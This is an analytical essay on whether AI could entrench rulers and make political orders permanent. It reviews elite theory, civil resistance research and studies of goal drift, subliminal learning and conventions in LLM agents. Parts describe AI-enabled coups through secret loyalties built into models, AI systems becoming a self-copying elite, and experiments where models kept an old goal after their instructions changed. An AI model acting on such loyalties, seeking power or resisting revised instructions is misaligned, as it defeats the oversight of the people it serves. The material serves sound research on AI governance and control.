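Ambitious people without money or connections have usually risen by being useful to someone powerful. They passed an examination, took an army commission, organised for a party or wrote for a newspaper. AI could close all of these routes, because each depends on an employer who needs a capable person and has no cheaper way to get the work done.

Other routes to power depend on controlling something that AI needs. The people who train a model, or can alter it afterwards, could change how every copy in every ministry behaves. Chips and electricity are also sources of power, since one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced chips, and whoever supplies a data centre with electricity can cut it off. The last route is the right to give instructions. If AI systems obey whoever lawfully holds the office of finance minister, politicians will fight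 over that office and over who decides what "lawfully" means.

These positions would be fewer than the old ones, and people would reach them differently. A large state hires thousands of junior officials a year, often by open competition, but it might need only a few dozen people to oversee its AI models, and those already in charge would choose the overseers. People acquire chip factories and power stations mainly by buying or inheriting them. Technical skill might also stop being a way in if AI systems learn to train and check their successors without human engineers.

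So far, though, AI has brought new people into the elite. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, and the heads of both now negotiate with governments. Mosca would have predicted this, since they offer a service that has suddenly become valuable. The circulation of elites might therefore speed up for some years before it stops. The people who closed the elite to newcomers could be recent arrivals themselves, as the Bolsheviks were.

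Voters can elect someone whose skills no employer wants, so a democracy could keep admitting outsiders to its highest offices after AI had taken over the civil service. It is less certain that these outsiders would have real control. Michels found that elected leaders needed expert knowledge to manage a party, and a new minister who relied entirely on AI systems chosen by earlier governments might struggle to change anything.

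### Why those at the top might still change

Members of a closed elite can still fight one another. In 1433 the Albizzi family, which led Florence's government, had Cosimo de' Medici exiled. A year later Cosimo returned and the Albizzi went into exile. Both families were already prominent at the time of the 1427 tax survey, so Florence changed its rulers without drawing them from a lower class. The owners of AI companies, data centres and armies could fight in the same way, and their agreements might last no longer than those between Florentine families.

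Quarrels within an elite have often helped outsiders, because each side needs supporters. The Medici relied on many families that had only recently entered politics, and rewarded them with offices. An owner whose AI systems can plan, spy and fight has less to gain from human allies. A few families or companies could then take power from one another for centuries without bringing in people with a different experience of life. Particular outcomes would still erode, since each winner might rewrite the rules. Predicting how long an order would last therefore requires knowing how often such fights occur as well as how closed the elite is.

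AI could also strengthen outsiders. Michels thought members lost control of their organisations because they lacked the knowledge to supervise their leaders. Early Italian farmworkers' leagues tried to prevent this by opening their accounts to everyone, partly so that each member could learn bookkeeping and be ready to take over. This was practical only in small organisations. With a good AI assistant, any member of a large union could examine its accounts, question a proposed deal with employers and draft an alternative. A new party could produce detailed policies without an office full of researchers. Leaders would be much easier to replace, and the main cause of oligarchy that Michels identified would weaken.

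This argument seems right where outsiders and rulers can use AI of similar quality and the contest depends mostly on knowledge. It is weaker where the contest depends on how much AI each side can run. If a government can run a million copies of a model and its opponents can run a thousand, the opponents may understand the budget fully and still lose every dispute in which the government can investigate, litigate and campaign on a thousand times the scale. Wide access to models would therefore do little to keep elites circulating unless access to computing power were also fairly wide. A government that wanted to stay closed would have reason to restrict both.

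The AI systems could become the new elite. Michels described how a delegate begins as the servant of an organisation, acquires knowledge that the members lack, becomes indispensable and finally acts without consulting them. Almost every step could apply to an AI system that runs a ministry. Officials would read its summaries, then stop checking them, and after twenty years nobody would remember how to prepare a budget without it.

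But Michels also gave the process a psychological cause. Delegates come to regard their office as their own property and threaten reprisals if they do not get it back. An AI system without such an attachment might remain indispensable for centuries and still hand over control when its principals asked. If it had ambitions of its own, the human elite would lose its place much as Pareto's aristocracies did, to more capable subordinates on whom it had come to depend. But the new AI elite could copy itself whenever it needed more talent, so it would not have to recruit from below.

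## Whether rulers would still need people's cooperation

A ruling group that no longer recruits outsiders may still need them to obey. Regimes have fallen within days because soldiers refused to shoot or officials refused to give the order. If machines replaced these soldiers and officials, people would lose one of the oldest ways of ending a political order, unless rulers came to depend on their cooperation for something else.

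### What rulers need from others

Gene Sharp, an American political scientist, argued in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973) that rulers have almost no power of their own. Their money comes from people who pay taxes, their information from clerks and informers, and their force from soldiers who follow orders. People obey out of habit, fear, self-interest or a sense of duty, and any of these can weaken. If enough people stop obeying a government, it can no longer get its orders carried out.

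Rulers don't need everyone's cooperation, though. Forced labourers can at least work slowly, but a minority that a government wants to expel has very little cooperation to withhold.

*The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith and two colleagues, tries to specify whose cooperation a leader needs. It defines the selectorate as everyone who could in principle help choose the leader, and the winning coalition as the members of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in office. A leader who needs millions of voters has to provide things that benefit nearly everybody, such as roads and courts, while one who needs a thousand generals and officials can simply pay them.

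Supporters stay loyal partly because a new leader might drop them. A supporter's chance of a place in the next leader's coalition is roughly the size of the coalition divided by the size of the selectorate. With 1,000 supporters and a selectorate of 100,000, the chance is 1 per cent, so a general paid $1 million a year would, by helping to replace the leader, trade that salary for an expected value of about $10,000 a year.

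By this reasoning, AI that let a ruler stay in power with only 100 supporters would make each of them richer and more loyal. But the theory assumes that the ruler can replace any supporter with someone else from the selectorate, and a ruler could not replace engineers whose skills nobody else had.

The threat of revolt can also influence rulers, even if no revolt happens. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, argue that leaders liberalise when the masses are the greater threat and concentrate power when insiders are. If machine police ended the fear of revolt, rulers would therefore have one less reason to reform.

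Insiders have been a greater danger to most dictators than popular uprisings. Milan Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) counts 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed 205 of them and popular uprisings removed 32. Svolik describes a dilemma behind these figures. A ruler who relies on the army to suppress crowds has to give it weapons and money, and the army can then demand more or take over.

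Obedient machines would remove this dilemma, so rulers may have a stronger motive to automate the palace guard than the riot police. But regimes often survive coups, so ending coups might extend rulers' time in office more than the life of their regimes.

### When soldiers and officials refused

On the evening of 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government. Thousands of police, soldiers and workers' militiamen were waiting, and the local newspaper had printed a militia commander's threat to use weapons. Some militiamen stayed at home. Three local party secretaries joined the conductor Kurt Masur in a public appeal for calm. Helmut Hackenberg, the party's acting district head, phoned Berlin for instructions, got no clear answer in time and let the march go ahead. Erich Honecker lost the leadership nine days later, and the Berlin Wall opened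 on 9 November.

In Moscow in August 1991, coup plotters planned to storm the Russian parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance. Several tank crews sent to the building had already gone over to Yeltsin. Officers of Alpha, a KGB special forces unit, expected an assault to kill many civilians and refused to take part. Senior air force and paratroop commanders stayed in touch with Yeltsin while appearing to obey the plotters. After three young men died in a clash with armoured vehicles, the defence minister withdrew the troops.

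In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the 38th Army against protesters in Beijing, but his refusal did not prevent the crackdown. Other officers took his place, and in early June the army killed at least several hundred people. A court martial jailed Xu.

Whether refusing an order stops a ruler depends on how easily the ruler can find someone else to carry it out. If a ruler needs all of ten army units, and each has a 30 per cent chance of refusing independently of the others, the chance that at least one refuses is 97 per cent. If the ruler needs only one of the ten, the order fails only if they all refuse, and the chance of that is about six in a million. In practice refusals spread from one unit to another, so the difference is smaller, but an army of machines would put rulers much closer to the second case.

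The forces in Leipzig never received an order to shoot, because the officials who could have given it hesitated. Replacing the soldiers with machines would not by itself have changed that. A government with a robot army could still lose power this way if its leaders quarrelled or lost their nerve, so the ruler would have to remove the hesitant officials as well as the soldiers.

### How often mass resistance succeeds

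These cases could be exceptions. In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Stephan and Chenoweth (2008) compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which sought to bring down a government, end a foreign occupation or secede. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent. Stephan and Chenoweth argue that nonviolent campaigns attract more people, and that violence against them is more likely to turn a government's own supporters against it.

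Among campaigns that governments met with violence, those with large-scale defections by the security forces were more than four times as likely to succeed. This may be partly because soldiers often change sides once a government is already losing. Stephan and Chenoweth also expected nonviolent methods to make defections more likely, but found no significant effect.

About 52 per cent of the successful nonviolent campaigns involved such defections, so nearly half succeeded without them. Other people's cooperation can matter just as much. In South Africa, many white business owners turned against apartheid after strikes, boycotts and sanctions. A ruler who automated only the army would still be exposed to such pressure.

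Critics have strongly challenged the comparison between peaceful and violent campaigns. In *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, Dworschak (2023) reran the main statistical models from Chenoweth and Stephan's 2011 book using the same data. The two most thorough models used only 134 campaigns, and adding one failed nonviolent campaign was enough, on average, to overturn the main finding. Such failures are easy to miss because peaceful movements that collapse early rarely make international news. Dworschak cites a search by Fabrice Lehoucq that found 13 South American campaigns missing from the data. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those succeeded.

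Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, found that the book misreported some results and that other results changed after modest adjustments to the models. They concluded that the data give no clear basis for claiming that nonviolent campaigns are substantially more effective, though they do not claim that nonviolence backfires.

The critics do not deny that mass refusal has sometimes brought rulers down, and if it has, rulers have depended on cooperation. That matters more for the question of permanence than whether peaceful campaigns do better than violent ones. But if the data omit many failures, refusal has worked less than 53 per cent of the time.

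Nonviolent resistance has been succeeding less often. According to Chenoweth's *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), the success rate of nonviolent campaigns peaked at 65 per cent in the 1990s and has been below 34 per cent since 2010. Armed campaigns have done even worse, with a success rate of 8 per cent since 2010. Chenoweth mainly blamed changes in the movements. At their peaks, campaigns in the 1990s involved an average of 2.7 per cent of the population, compared with 1.3 per cent for those since 2010. Chenoweth also thought the recent campaigns relied too much on demonstrations and too little on strikes.

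Five years later Chenoweth emphasised a decline in defections among security forces more, according to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025). In 2000 Serbian police ignored an order to fire on a crowd in Belgrade, and some later said they thought they had seen a friend or cousin there. Governments have since trained their forces to resist such feelings, purged officers of doubtful loyalty and borrowed troops from abroad. Saudi soldiers went to Bahrain in 2011, and the uprising there failed. More than 3.5 per cent of the population had taken part, a level at which campaigns almost always succeed.

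Much of this decline happened before AI could do the work of soldiers or officials, which shows that rulers can reduce their dependence on reluctant citizens by older methods. A machine would have no relatives in the crowd, and rulers would not need to purge it or get a foreign ally's permission to use it.

Governments still fall when security forces refuse to suppress protests. *Why Gen-Z Is Rising* (Chenoweth and Cebul, 2026) describes a wave of youth protests with very mixed results. In Bangladesh, security forces killed hundreds of people in July 2024, but the protests grew. In August, army commanders decided that their troops would not fire on civilians to enforce a curfew, and the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, fled the next day. In Madagascar in 2025, an army unit sided with the protesters, and the military then took power. In Tanzania, the security forces obeyed, and more than a thousand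 people died in a crackdown after an election late that year.

### Replacing soldiers, officials and informers

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could allow a few people, or even one, to seize power without the many helpers that coups have needed. In one of their scenarios, a head of government fills the army and civil service with AI systems that obey the leader personally. In another, someone at an AI company builds a secret loyalty into systems that the state later adopts. In a third, a small group has sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion or cyberattack. Established democracies would be at risk too, because they have relied on soldiers and officials to refuse illegal orders.

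Their paper is mostly about taking power, but the same AI systems could help a ruler keep it, because strikes and resignations would lose most of their effect.

Informers might be the easiest people for rulers to replace with AI. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 staff and around 180,000 informers, together roughly one person in 60. Many reports went largely unused because nobody had time to compare them. AI systems could compare them, and would not protect a neighbour out of pity. But better information would not have saved the East German government, because the Stasi already knew that the Leipzig march was coming, and the government fell because its officials were unwilling to use force.

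A ruler who replaced these people with AI systems would have to trust those systems. In an online discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups*, a commenter pointed out that someone who seizes power with AI cannot easily use people to control the AI at the same time. The ruler would face the risk of untrustworthy AI systems instead of disloyal guards, and would have few loyal people left to help if the systems did prove untrustworthy.

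### Facial recognition in China

The best evidence on whether AI already helps to prevent unrest concerns facial recognition, a simpler technology than advanced AI. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined news reports of unrest in China with records of local police purchases. When unrest in an area rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it normally varies), purchases of facial-recognition AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

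Because police bought the technology where they expected trouble, the researchers could not test whether it worked by comparing areas with more and less of it. They used the weather instead. When people are already protesting elsewhere in the country, some kinds of weather make a local protest more likely. Where police had one standard deviation more facial-recognition AI, such weather had about a quarter less effect on unrest. The effect was half as large where they had similarly larger stocks of both AI and high-resolution cameras. AI bought by other government agencies made no noticeable difference, which suggests that the areas with more police AI were not calmer simply because they were better run.

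The main estimate is rather uncertain, since it is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level. Protests in China are usually about local matters such as unpaid wages or seized land, and few threaten the Communist Party. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's political stability depends mainly on AI.

Police departments hired fewer people in the year after they bought the technology, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. AI seems to have replaced some police officers and increased the need for others. Companies that won contracts after local unrest produced about 49 per cent more software within two years, including products for commercial customers. The regime's purchases could become a self-replicating cause in Stinchcombe's sense if the AI helps it stay in power and it then buys more.

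### Governments that do not need taxpayers

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) develops the comparison with oil states that Kulveit and colleagues also draw. A government that relies on taxing people's work benefits from educating them, keeping them healthy and protecting their property, while one that relies on selling oil needs only enough workers to extract and ship it. Drago and Laine expect governments that rely on taxes from AI companies to neglect their citizens in the same way.

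However, oil states have treated their people very differently from one another. *The Intelligence Curse* takes an example from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea, both ruled by long-serving autocrats, each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. Oman expanded public services quickly, and child deaths there fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, the president's circle kept most of the money, and infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109.

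Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share oil income when they fear revolt. Oman's sultan, for example, came to power in 1970 during a rebellion in the south. Drago and Laine doubt that this fear would protect people from a government with advanced AI, because such a government could detect nearly every serious threat early and use cheap autonomous drones against armed rebels. They also expect AI to be worse than oil because it will not run out and could replace soldiers and administrators as well as taxpayers.

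Their comparison is mainly about how governments treat people. Researchers have disagreed about whether such governments also last longer. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014), finding that oil did hinder democracy after governments took control of their oil industries in the 1970s. Until then, they argued, foreign companies had kept much of the profit.

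Joseph Wright, Erica Frantz and Barbara Geddes found in *Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival* (2015) that rising oil income helped autocracies last, mainly by making it less likely that a rival autocratic group would overthrow them. Oil income also raised military spending, so rulers may have used the money to keep their officers content. If so, oil has prolonged regimes partly by paying for the loyalty of officers whom AI might make unnecessary.

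Oil revenue has not made regimes permanent. In the autumn of 1978, striking oil workers cut Iran's production from about six million barrels a day to about 1.5 million, and the Shah left the country in January 1979. Oil revenue had let him do without most people's taxes, but he still needed workers to pump the oil. Governments that relied on AI for their revenue would be similarly vulnerable for as long as they needed people to run data centres and power stations.

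Drago and Laine may also be too pessimistic about poverty. If AI makes food, housing and medicine very cheap, a ruler could keep everyone comfortable for a tiny share of national income. Even people with no power to demand these things might receive them, and they would have less reason to rebel. They would live better than people in Equatorial Guinea do, but their comfort could make the regime last even longer.

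### Who could still refuse

AI depends on engineers, chip makers and electricity suppliers, who would have different kinds of power over a ruler. A foreign chip maker could refuse new orders, but the chips already in a government's data centres would keep working for years. The refusal might stop a regime from expanding without helping protesters who need it to fall within days. Power station workers could cut off electricity within minutes, but a ruler could replace them with loyal staff and later with machines.

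Even a few indispensable people could make a regime fragile. If five engineers could each disable the ruler's machines, and each had a 1 per cent chance per year of doing so, the total risk would be about 5 per cent a year, as high as an ordinary dictatorship's. A ruler would therefore have to prevent any single engineer from doing this. Requiring several people to approve any change would help, but it would also let any one of them block changes the ruler wanted.

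Developers could build AI systems that refuse unlawful orders, as Davidson and colleagues recommend. This could be a strong protection against coups, since an army of such systems would refuse a leader's order to act against parliament. Someone would have to check that the systems contained no secret loyalties and that no small group could retrain them.

Such systems would also need to work out which orders were lawful. The plotters of August 1991 announced that Gorbachev was too ill to govern and that the vice-president had taken over, as the constitution provided. Officers reached different conclusions, which helped to defeat the coup. If one AI model ran the whole army, every unit would probably reach the same conclusion. If that model had a 30 per cent chance of refusing an order, there would then be a 30 per cent chance that the whole army refused, and otherwise every unit would obey.

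AI systems that obeyed the law would be much less help in ending a dictatorship that had already written the laws. The Leipzig march was illegal under East German law, and a strictly law-abiding machine might have dispersed it. An AI system could do what the militiamen who stayed at home did only if it refused some lawful orders because they were wrong. Few governments, democratic or not, would willingly buy an army of such systems.

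Citizens can also use AI to organise. Chenoweth's research group at Harvard has been studying whether AI tools could help movements plan and find weak points among a regime's allies, according to Harvard Magazine. Protesters already organise online, and in 2025 young activists in Nepal used the messaging platform Discord to choose an interim government after the old one fell. But Chenoweth thinks that because demonstrations are now easier to arrange, they put less pressure on governments.

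AI might help more with persuading the few people a ruler still relied on. Chenoweth and two colleagues have found that a small movement can set off a cascade of defections among a ruler's supporters if it targets the right ones. But a ruler who depends on fifty people can watch all of them closely and pay each of them a fortune.

People will have more leverage before governments automate the jobs of soldiers and officials than afterwards. *The Intelligence Curse* cites a study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but countries that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway had been a stable democracy for decades before it found oil, and its sovereign wealth fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen. The equivalent for AI would be for parliaments, courts and armed forces to set conditions while the state still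 needs human soldiers and officials. For example, they could insist that no single person can command or retrain the machines that replace these workers.

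## Whether AI systems would drift or split into factions

AI systems that replaced soldiers and officials would preserve a political order only if they kept to the aims their rulers gave them. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution could ensure this, partly because it can copy software exactly and compare the copies. Human institutions have never had this check, because a clerk who quietly changes their mind has no copy who still holds the old opinion. But comparing copies corrects only some kinds of change, and copies that do different work for different people could come to disagree.

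### What copies can correct

Suppose an institution keeps three copies of an AI system in storage, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of going wrong, for example because a disk fails. Once a year the institution compares them and overwrites any copy that differs from the other two. This fails only if at least two copies go wrong in the same year. If each copy fails independently with probability p, the chance of that is

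3p²(1 − p) + p³

The first term covers the three ways exactly two copies can fail, and the second covers the failure of all three. With p = 0.001, the total is about 3 in a million. With five copies, three would have to fail, so the chance drops to about 1 in 100 million. The institution would then have about a 1 per cent chance of losing the original in a million years. These figures overstate the risk, because two copies that failed at random would rarely contain the same error, so the institution would usually notice that something was wrong.

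Regular repair matters as much as the number of copies. If the institution left its three copies alone for a thousand years, each would have a 63 per cent chance of having gone wrong. There would be a 69 per cent chance that at least two had, so a majority vote would be less reliable than a single copy.

Extra copies, like extra safeguards, do little to protect against a flaw they all share. If a faulty software update had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of reaching every copy, five hundred copies would be hardly safer than three. The institution could store copies on different hardware and have separate teams write the software that checks them, but separate teams often make the same mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program, each written by a different programmer, and found that the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than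 would be expected by chance.

Voting also preserves any mistake in the original. If the first AI system misunderstood its founders, all its copies would share the misunderstanding, and each yearly repair would restore it.

An AI system at work is harder to check than one in storage, because it is supposed to change as it learns. After a year in different ministries, two copies might differ in millions of places, and counting the differences would not show whether their aims still matched. The institution could give both copies the same test cases and compare their decisions. A disagreement would show that at least one had changed, but both could still be wrong even if they agreed.

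### When an instruction meets a new world

Copying an instruction perfectly may not settle what it means. Since 1791 the Fourth Amendment to the American constitution has protected people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches. In 1928 the Supreme Court ruled that federal agents who tapped telephone lines outside a suspect's home had not searched it, because they had not gone in. In 1967, although the amendment's wording had not changed, the Court ruled that agents had carried out a search when they attached a listening device to the outside of a public telephone booth.

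Some of that change came from new judges, which an institution could avoid by consulting stored minds. But the judges of 1928 had split five to four, so people of the same generation reading the same text already disagreed. The people who wrote the amendment had never thought about telephones, so there may have been no fact about what they wanted.

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes a more basic version of this problem. Designers may define an agent's goal in terms of its ontology, which is its model of what the world contains. Suppose they tell it to keep a room at a certain temperature, and define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent later adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects, or at all. Its goal would then refer to nothing in the world as it now understands it.

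De Blanc's proposed solution is to translate the goal. Let O₀ be the old model, O₁ the new one, and U a function that gives every state in the old model a value. The agent needs a map φ from states in O₁ to states in O₀. The value of a new state s is then

U(φ(s))

The map φ can be probabilistic, so that a new state corresponds partly to one old state and partly to another, and its value is the weighted average of theirs. De Blanc chooses φ and a second map in the opposite direction so that each model predicts the other's behaviour as accurately as possible.

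He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The translation gave the new right-hand end a value of 1 and every other square 0, as one would hope.

The same translation would have worked less well for a different goal. It treats the middle square of the new corridor as about half the old second square and half the old third. If the designers had wanted the agent to stand in the second square, the middle one would now be worth about 0.5 to it, though nobody had chosen that value. De Blanc's program also found different solutions depending on where its search began, and he reported the best of ten attempts. If copies of one AI system each made such a translation independently, they could therefore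 end up with slightly different goals. He called the method ad hoc, and it would take too much computation for a large model of the world.

De Blanc also considers defining a goal by what the agent perceives, such as a reward signal, since the agent's inputs stay the same when its theories change. He finds this unsatisfactory because the agent might manipulate the signal instead of changing the world. In a political version, an AI army would obey any order carrying the ruler's digital signature. It would never face an ontological crisis, but it would also obey anyone who stole the key used to sign the orders.

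New technology could make many words in political instructions ambiguous. A law that passes the throne to the monarch's eldest child, for example, leaves unclear whether a digital copy of the monarch's brain counts as a child. A panel of stored judges could at least keep the rule from drifting by giving the same answer every time. But even a consistent answer to a question the founders never considered is partly a new rule, and a long-lived order would accumulate many such rules. How much this matters depends on the founders' aims. "Keep my family in power" would raise such questions far more often than "let nobody build nuclear weapons."

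### Agents that lose track of a goal

Researchers have begun to measure whether AI agents stick to a goal they understood at the start. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They first instructed each model either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The models then received news reports and emails from clients and colleagues in favour of the other goal, though none contained a direct order to switch.

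One study tested whether messages could pressure four models from 2024 into drifting from an assigned goal. It compared the share of the budget that each model invested according to its goal with and without this pressure. The pressure reduced that share by 51 to 93 percentage points when the goal was profit, and by 25 to 37 points when the goal was cutting emissions. Adding a reminder that this was the model's "one and only goal" greatly reduced the drift. The messages that caused the most drift appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which companies train their models to value. An AI official whose assignment conflicts with its earlier training might similarly drift back towards that training.

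Another test was similar to situations in which institutions confuse means with ends. The researchers told the models that their goal was to cut emissions, but that they should first make money until the fund reached a certain size. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of making money. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still invested new money correctly after 64 rounds, with more than 90,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of earlier text to process. In general, the models were better at choosing new investments than at selling old ones that no longer served their goal.

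Arike and colleagues suspected that the models were imitating their own past behaviour. The models drifted much less when the researchers replaced the money-making phase with one long message repeating a single token, so the length of the text was not the main cause of the drift. When they replaced the models' earlier replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of such replies. They called this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

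Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the same kind of pressure, and with a more explicit prompt, the newer models showed essentially no drift over 30 rounds. The researchers also had them take over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already steered away from its goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued its mistakes and generally made them worse. Models that reason at length before answering did better, though some identified the right goal and still failed to pursue it fully. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. After a longer handover that involved a change of goal, only GPT-5.1 did.

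An AI-staffed institution would go through many such handovers, as each system took over the files and unfinished business of its predecessor. Let d be the amount of drift on a scale from 0 to 1. If each successor keeps a share a of the drift it inherits and adds a small amount e of its own, then

dₙ₊₁ = a·dₙ + e

If each system inherits a times its predecessor's drift and adds a new error e, then with a at 0.9 and e at 0.01, drift levels off at e/(1 − a), or 0.1, however many handovers follow. If a is 1, the same small errors add up, and the original goal is gone after a hundred handovers. Correcting a predecessor's mistakes therefore matters more than making very few new ones. In Menon and colleagues' first handover test, a was close to zero for GPT-5.1 and above 1 for Qwen3-235B.

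Some models also had the opposite problem. In another test, the researchers let each model pursue profit for 15 rounds and then rewrote its opening instructions to demand lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, and the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons at length usually did too. A ruler who wanted permanence might welcome a system that ignored changes to its instructions, but this would be a problem if the ruler later needed to change them.

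Menon and colleagues also ran tests in a simulated emergency room, where a model had to put insured patients first while messages and deaths pushed it to treat the sickest first. The results suggested that inherited drift depends heavily on the setting, so a model's success at running a fund is weak evidence of how it would run a hospital or a ministry.

### Traits and habits that spread between models

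Successors can also inherit traits through their training. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model to love cats, asked it to continue lists of numbers, and removed anything that was not a number. A "student" model trained on these lists became more likely to name cats as its favourite animal. If disloyalty spread in the same way, an institution that used old AI systems to produce training data for new ones could pass on a flaw that no inspector would find in the data.

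Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the effect fragile. LoRA saves computation by training a small add-on to a model and leaving the original parameters unchanged. In the open models they studied, the trait usually passed on best when the add-on was medium-sized, and the effect disappeared when they retrained the whole model. They could not run the same check on OpenAI's models, in which Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably, because OpenAI does not publish how it retrains them.

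The effect also depended on the instructions that came before a question. One student model, trained with opening instructions that called it ChatGPT, mentioned wolves in about 98 per cent of its answers about animals when given the same instructions, but in about 1 per cent when the instructions called it Qwen. This makes subliminal learning an unreliable way to pass a trait down many generations, but it also makes the trait harder to detect. A test with slightly different instructions from those used in deployment would have missed it almost entirely.

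Groups of AI systems can also develop habits that none of their members had at first. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 copies of a language model play a naming game in random pairs. Each copy chose one of ten letters, gained 100 points if its partner chose the same letter and lost 50 otherwise. It could remember only its last five games, and nobody told it that it belonged to a group. With three of the four models tested, the whole group settled on one letter by about the fifteenth round.

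They then studied games with only two letters, Q and M. Copies of one model, starting with no memories, chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. By their third game they chose it about 56 per cent of the time, and the preference grew until groups tended to settle on M. Testing each copy alone before its first game would have revealed no bias. Ashery and colleagues therefore argue that developers should test the alignment of AI systems in groups as well as individually.

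Finally, they added copies that always used the other letter. In similar experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25 per cent was enough to change a group's convention. Among the AI groups, the share needed ranged from 2 per cent (one copy in 48) to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the letter. One model's groups abandoned the less popular letter without any committed minority.

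The copies were choosing between letters, and had no reason to prefer one except to match their partners. An AI police force would presumably not give up its ruler's goals as easily. But much of what officials do follows convention, such as how strictly they enforce a minor law or which reports they pass to their superiors. A few altered copies might change such habits across an institution while every other copy remained loyal.

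### Changing the instructions on purpose

So far, drift has meant a departure from instructions that stayed the same. People also change the instructions deliberately, as OpenAI has done with its Model Spec, the public document that describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI published the first version in 2024 and has revised it several times. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) compares it to a written constitution, which cannot anticipate every case and needs interpretation, explicit rulings and a process for amendment. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and dozens of people have contributed text. OpenAI often revises a passage because reasonable people read it differently.

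On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need to use good judgement where their instructions do not cover a situation. The company also retired most of its detailed guidance on style, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). An earlier version had presented a warm and empathetic manner as the default, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. The company's post of March 2026 still listed style among the document's main parts, so most of the style guidance was dropped between March and October.

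Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found that the most basic parts survived. The absolute limits, called red lines, are the same, and the chain of command, which ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, is fundamentally unchanged. But OpenAI removed sections that told the model to love humanity and be curious, and Mowshowitz objects that it treated these as matters of style. OpenAI also moved a rule about controlling the side effects of the model's actions from the highest level of authority to one that users can override, though this may make little practical difference.

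The people in charge changed their minds as they learned more about their models; no copy failed and no model misread its orders. A company that sells software has strong reasons to revise its rules. A regime that wanted to last would revise its rules less readily, but it would still face pressure to revise them whenever its AI systems became more capable or met cases that the rules did not cover. If it revised them twice a year and kept 99 per cent of the existing provisions each time, about 37 per cent of the original provisions would remain after fifty years.

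Whether AI systems resist such changes depends on what they are loyal to. A system loyal to a text would reject a revision that conflicted with it, while one loyal to the people who wrote the text, or to their lawful successors, would accept the revision. The new Model Spec clearly describes the second kind of system. It tells models to support oversight, correction and attempts to shut them down, and to raise disagreements openly. It also warns them against deciding privately what people "really" want, even when interpreting OpenAI's own instructions. These are sensible protections against a model that has gone wrong, but they also mean that an institution staffed by such models would change whenever its human leaders did.

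Founders who wanted permanence could build systems loyal to the text, but they would have to get the text right on the first attempt. If they found a mistake ten years later, their own army might prevent them from correcting it. They could compromise by fixing a few rules and leaving the rest open, as OpenAI has done in practice with its red lines. This would preserve less of the original order but is more plausible than preserving everything.

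### How copies could come to want different things

A political order could run its army, treasury and courts with copies of one AI model that all begin with the same aim, to preserve the constitution. The copies' aims could later diverge in several ways.

The copies have different tasks, and the treasury's copy spends decades cutting costs because a solvent state is more likely to survive. Some of the models in Arike and colleagues' experiment kept making money when they should have gone back to cutting emissions. The treasury's copy might likewise come to treat low spending as a goal in itself.

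Their memories differ too. The army's copy has seen three attempted invasions, while the treasury's has seen the army waste money on weapons it never used. When a neighbouring country begins to rearm, the two copies might reason carefully from the same aim and reach opposite conclusions about what the constitution needs to survive.

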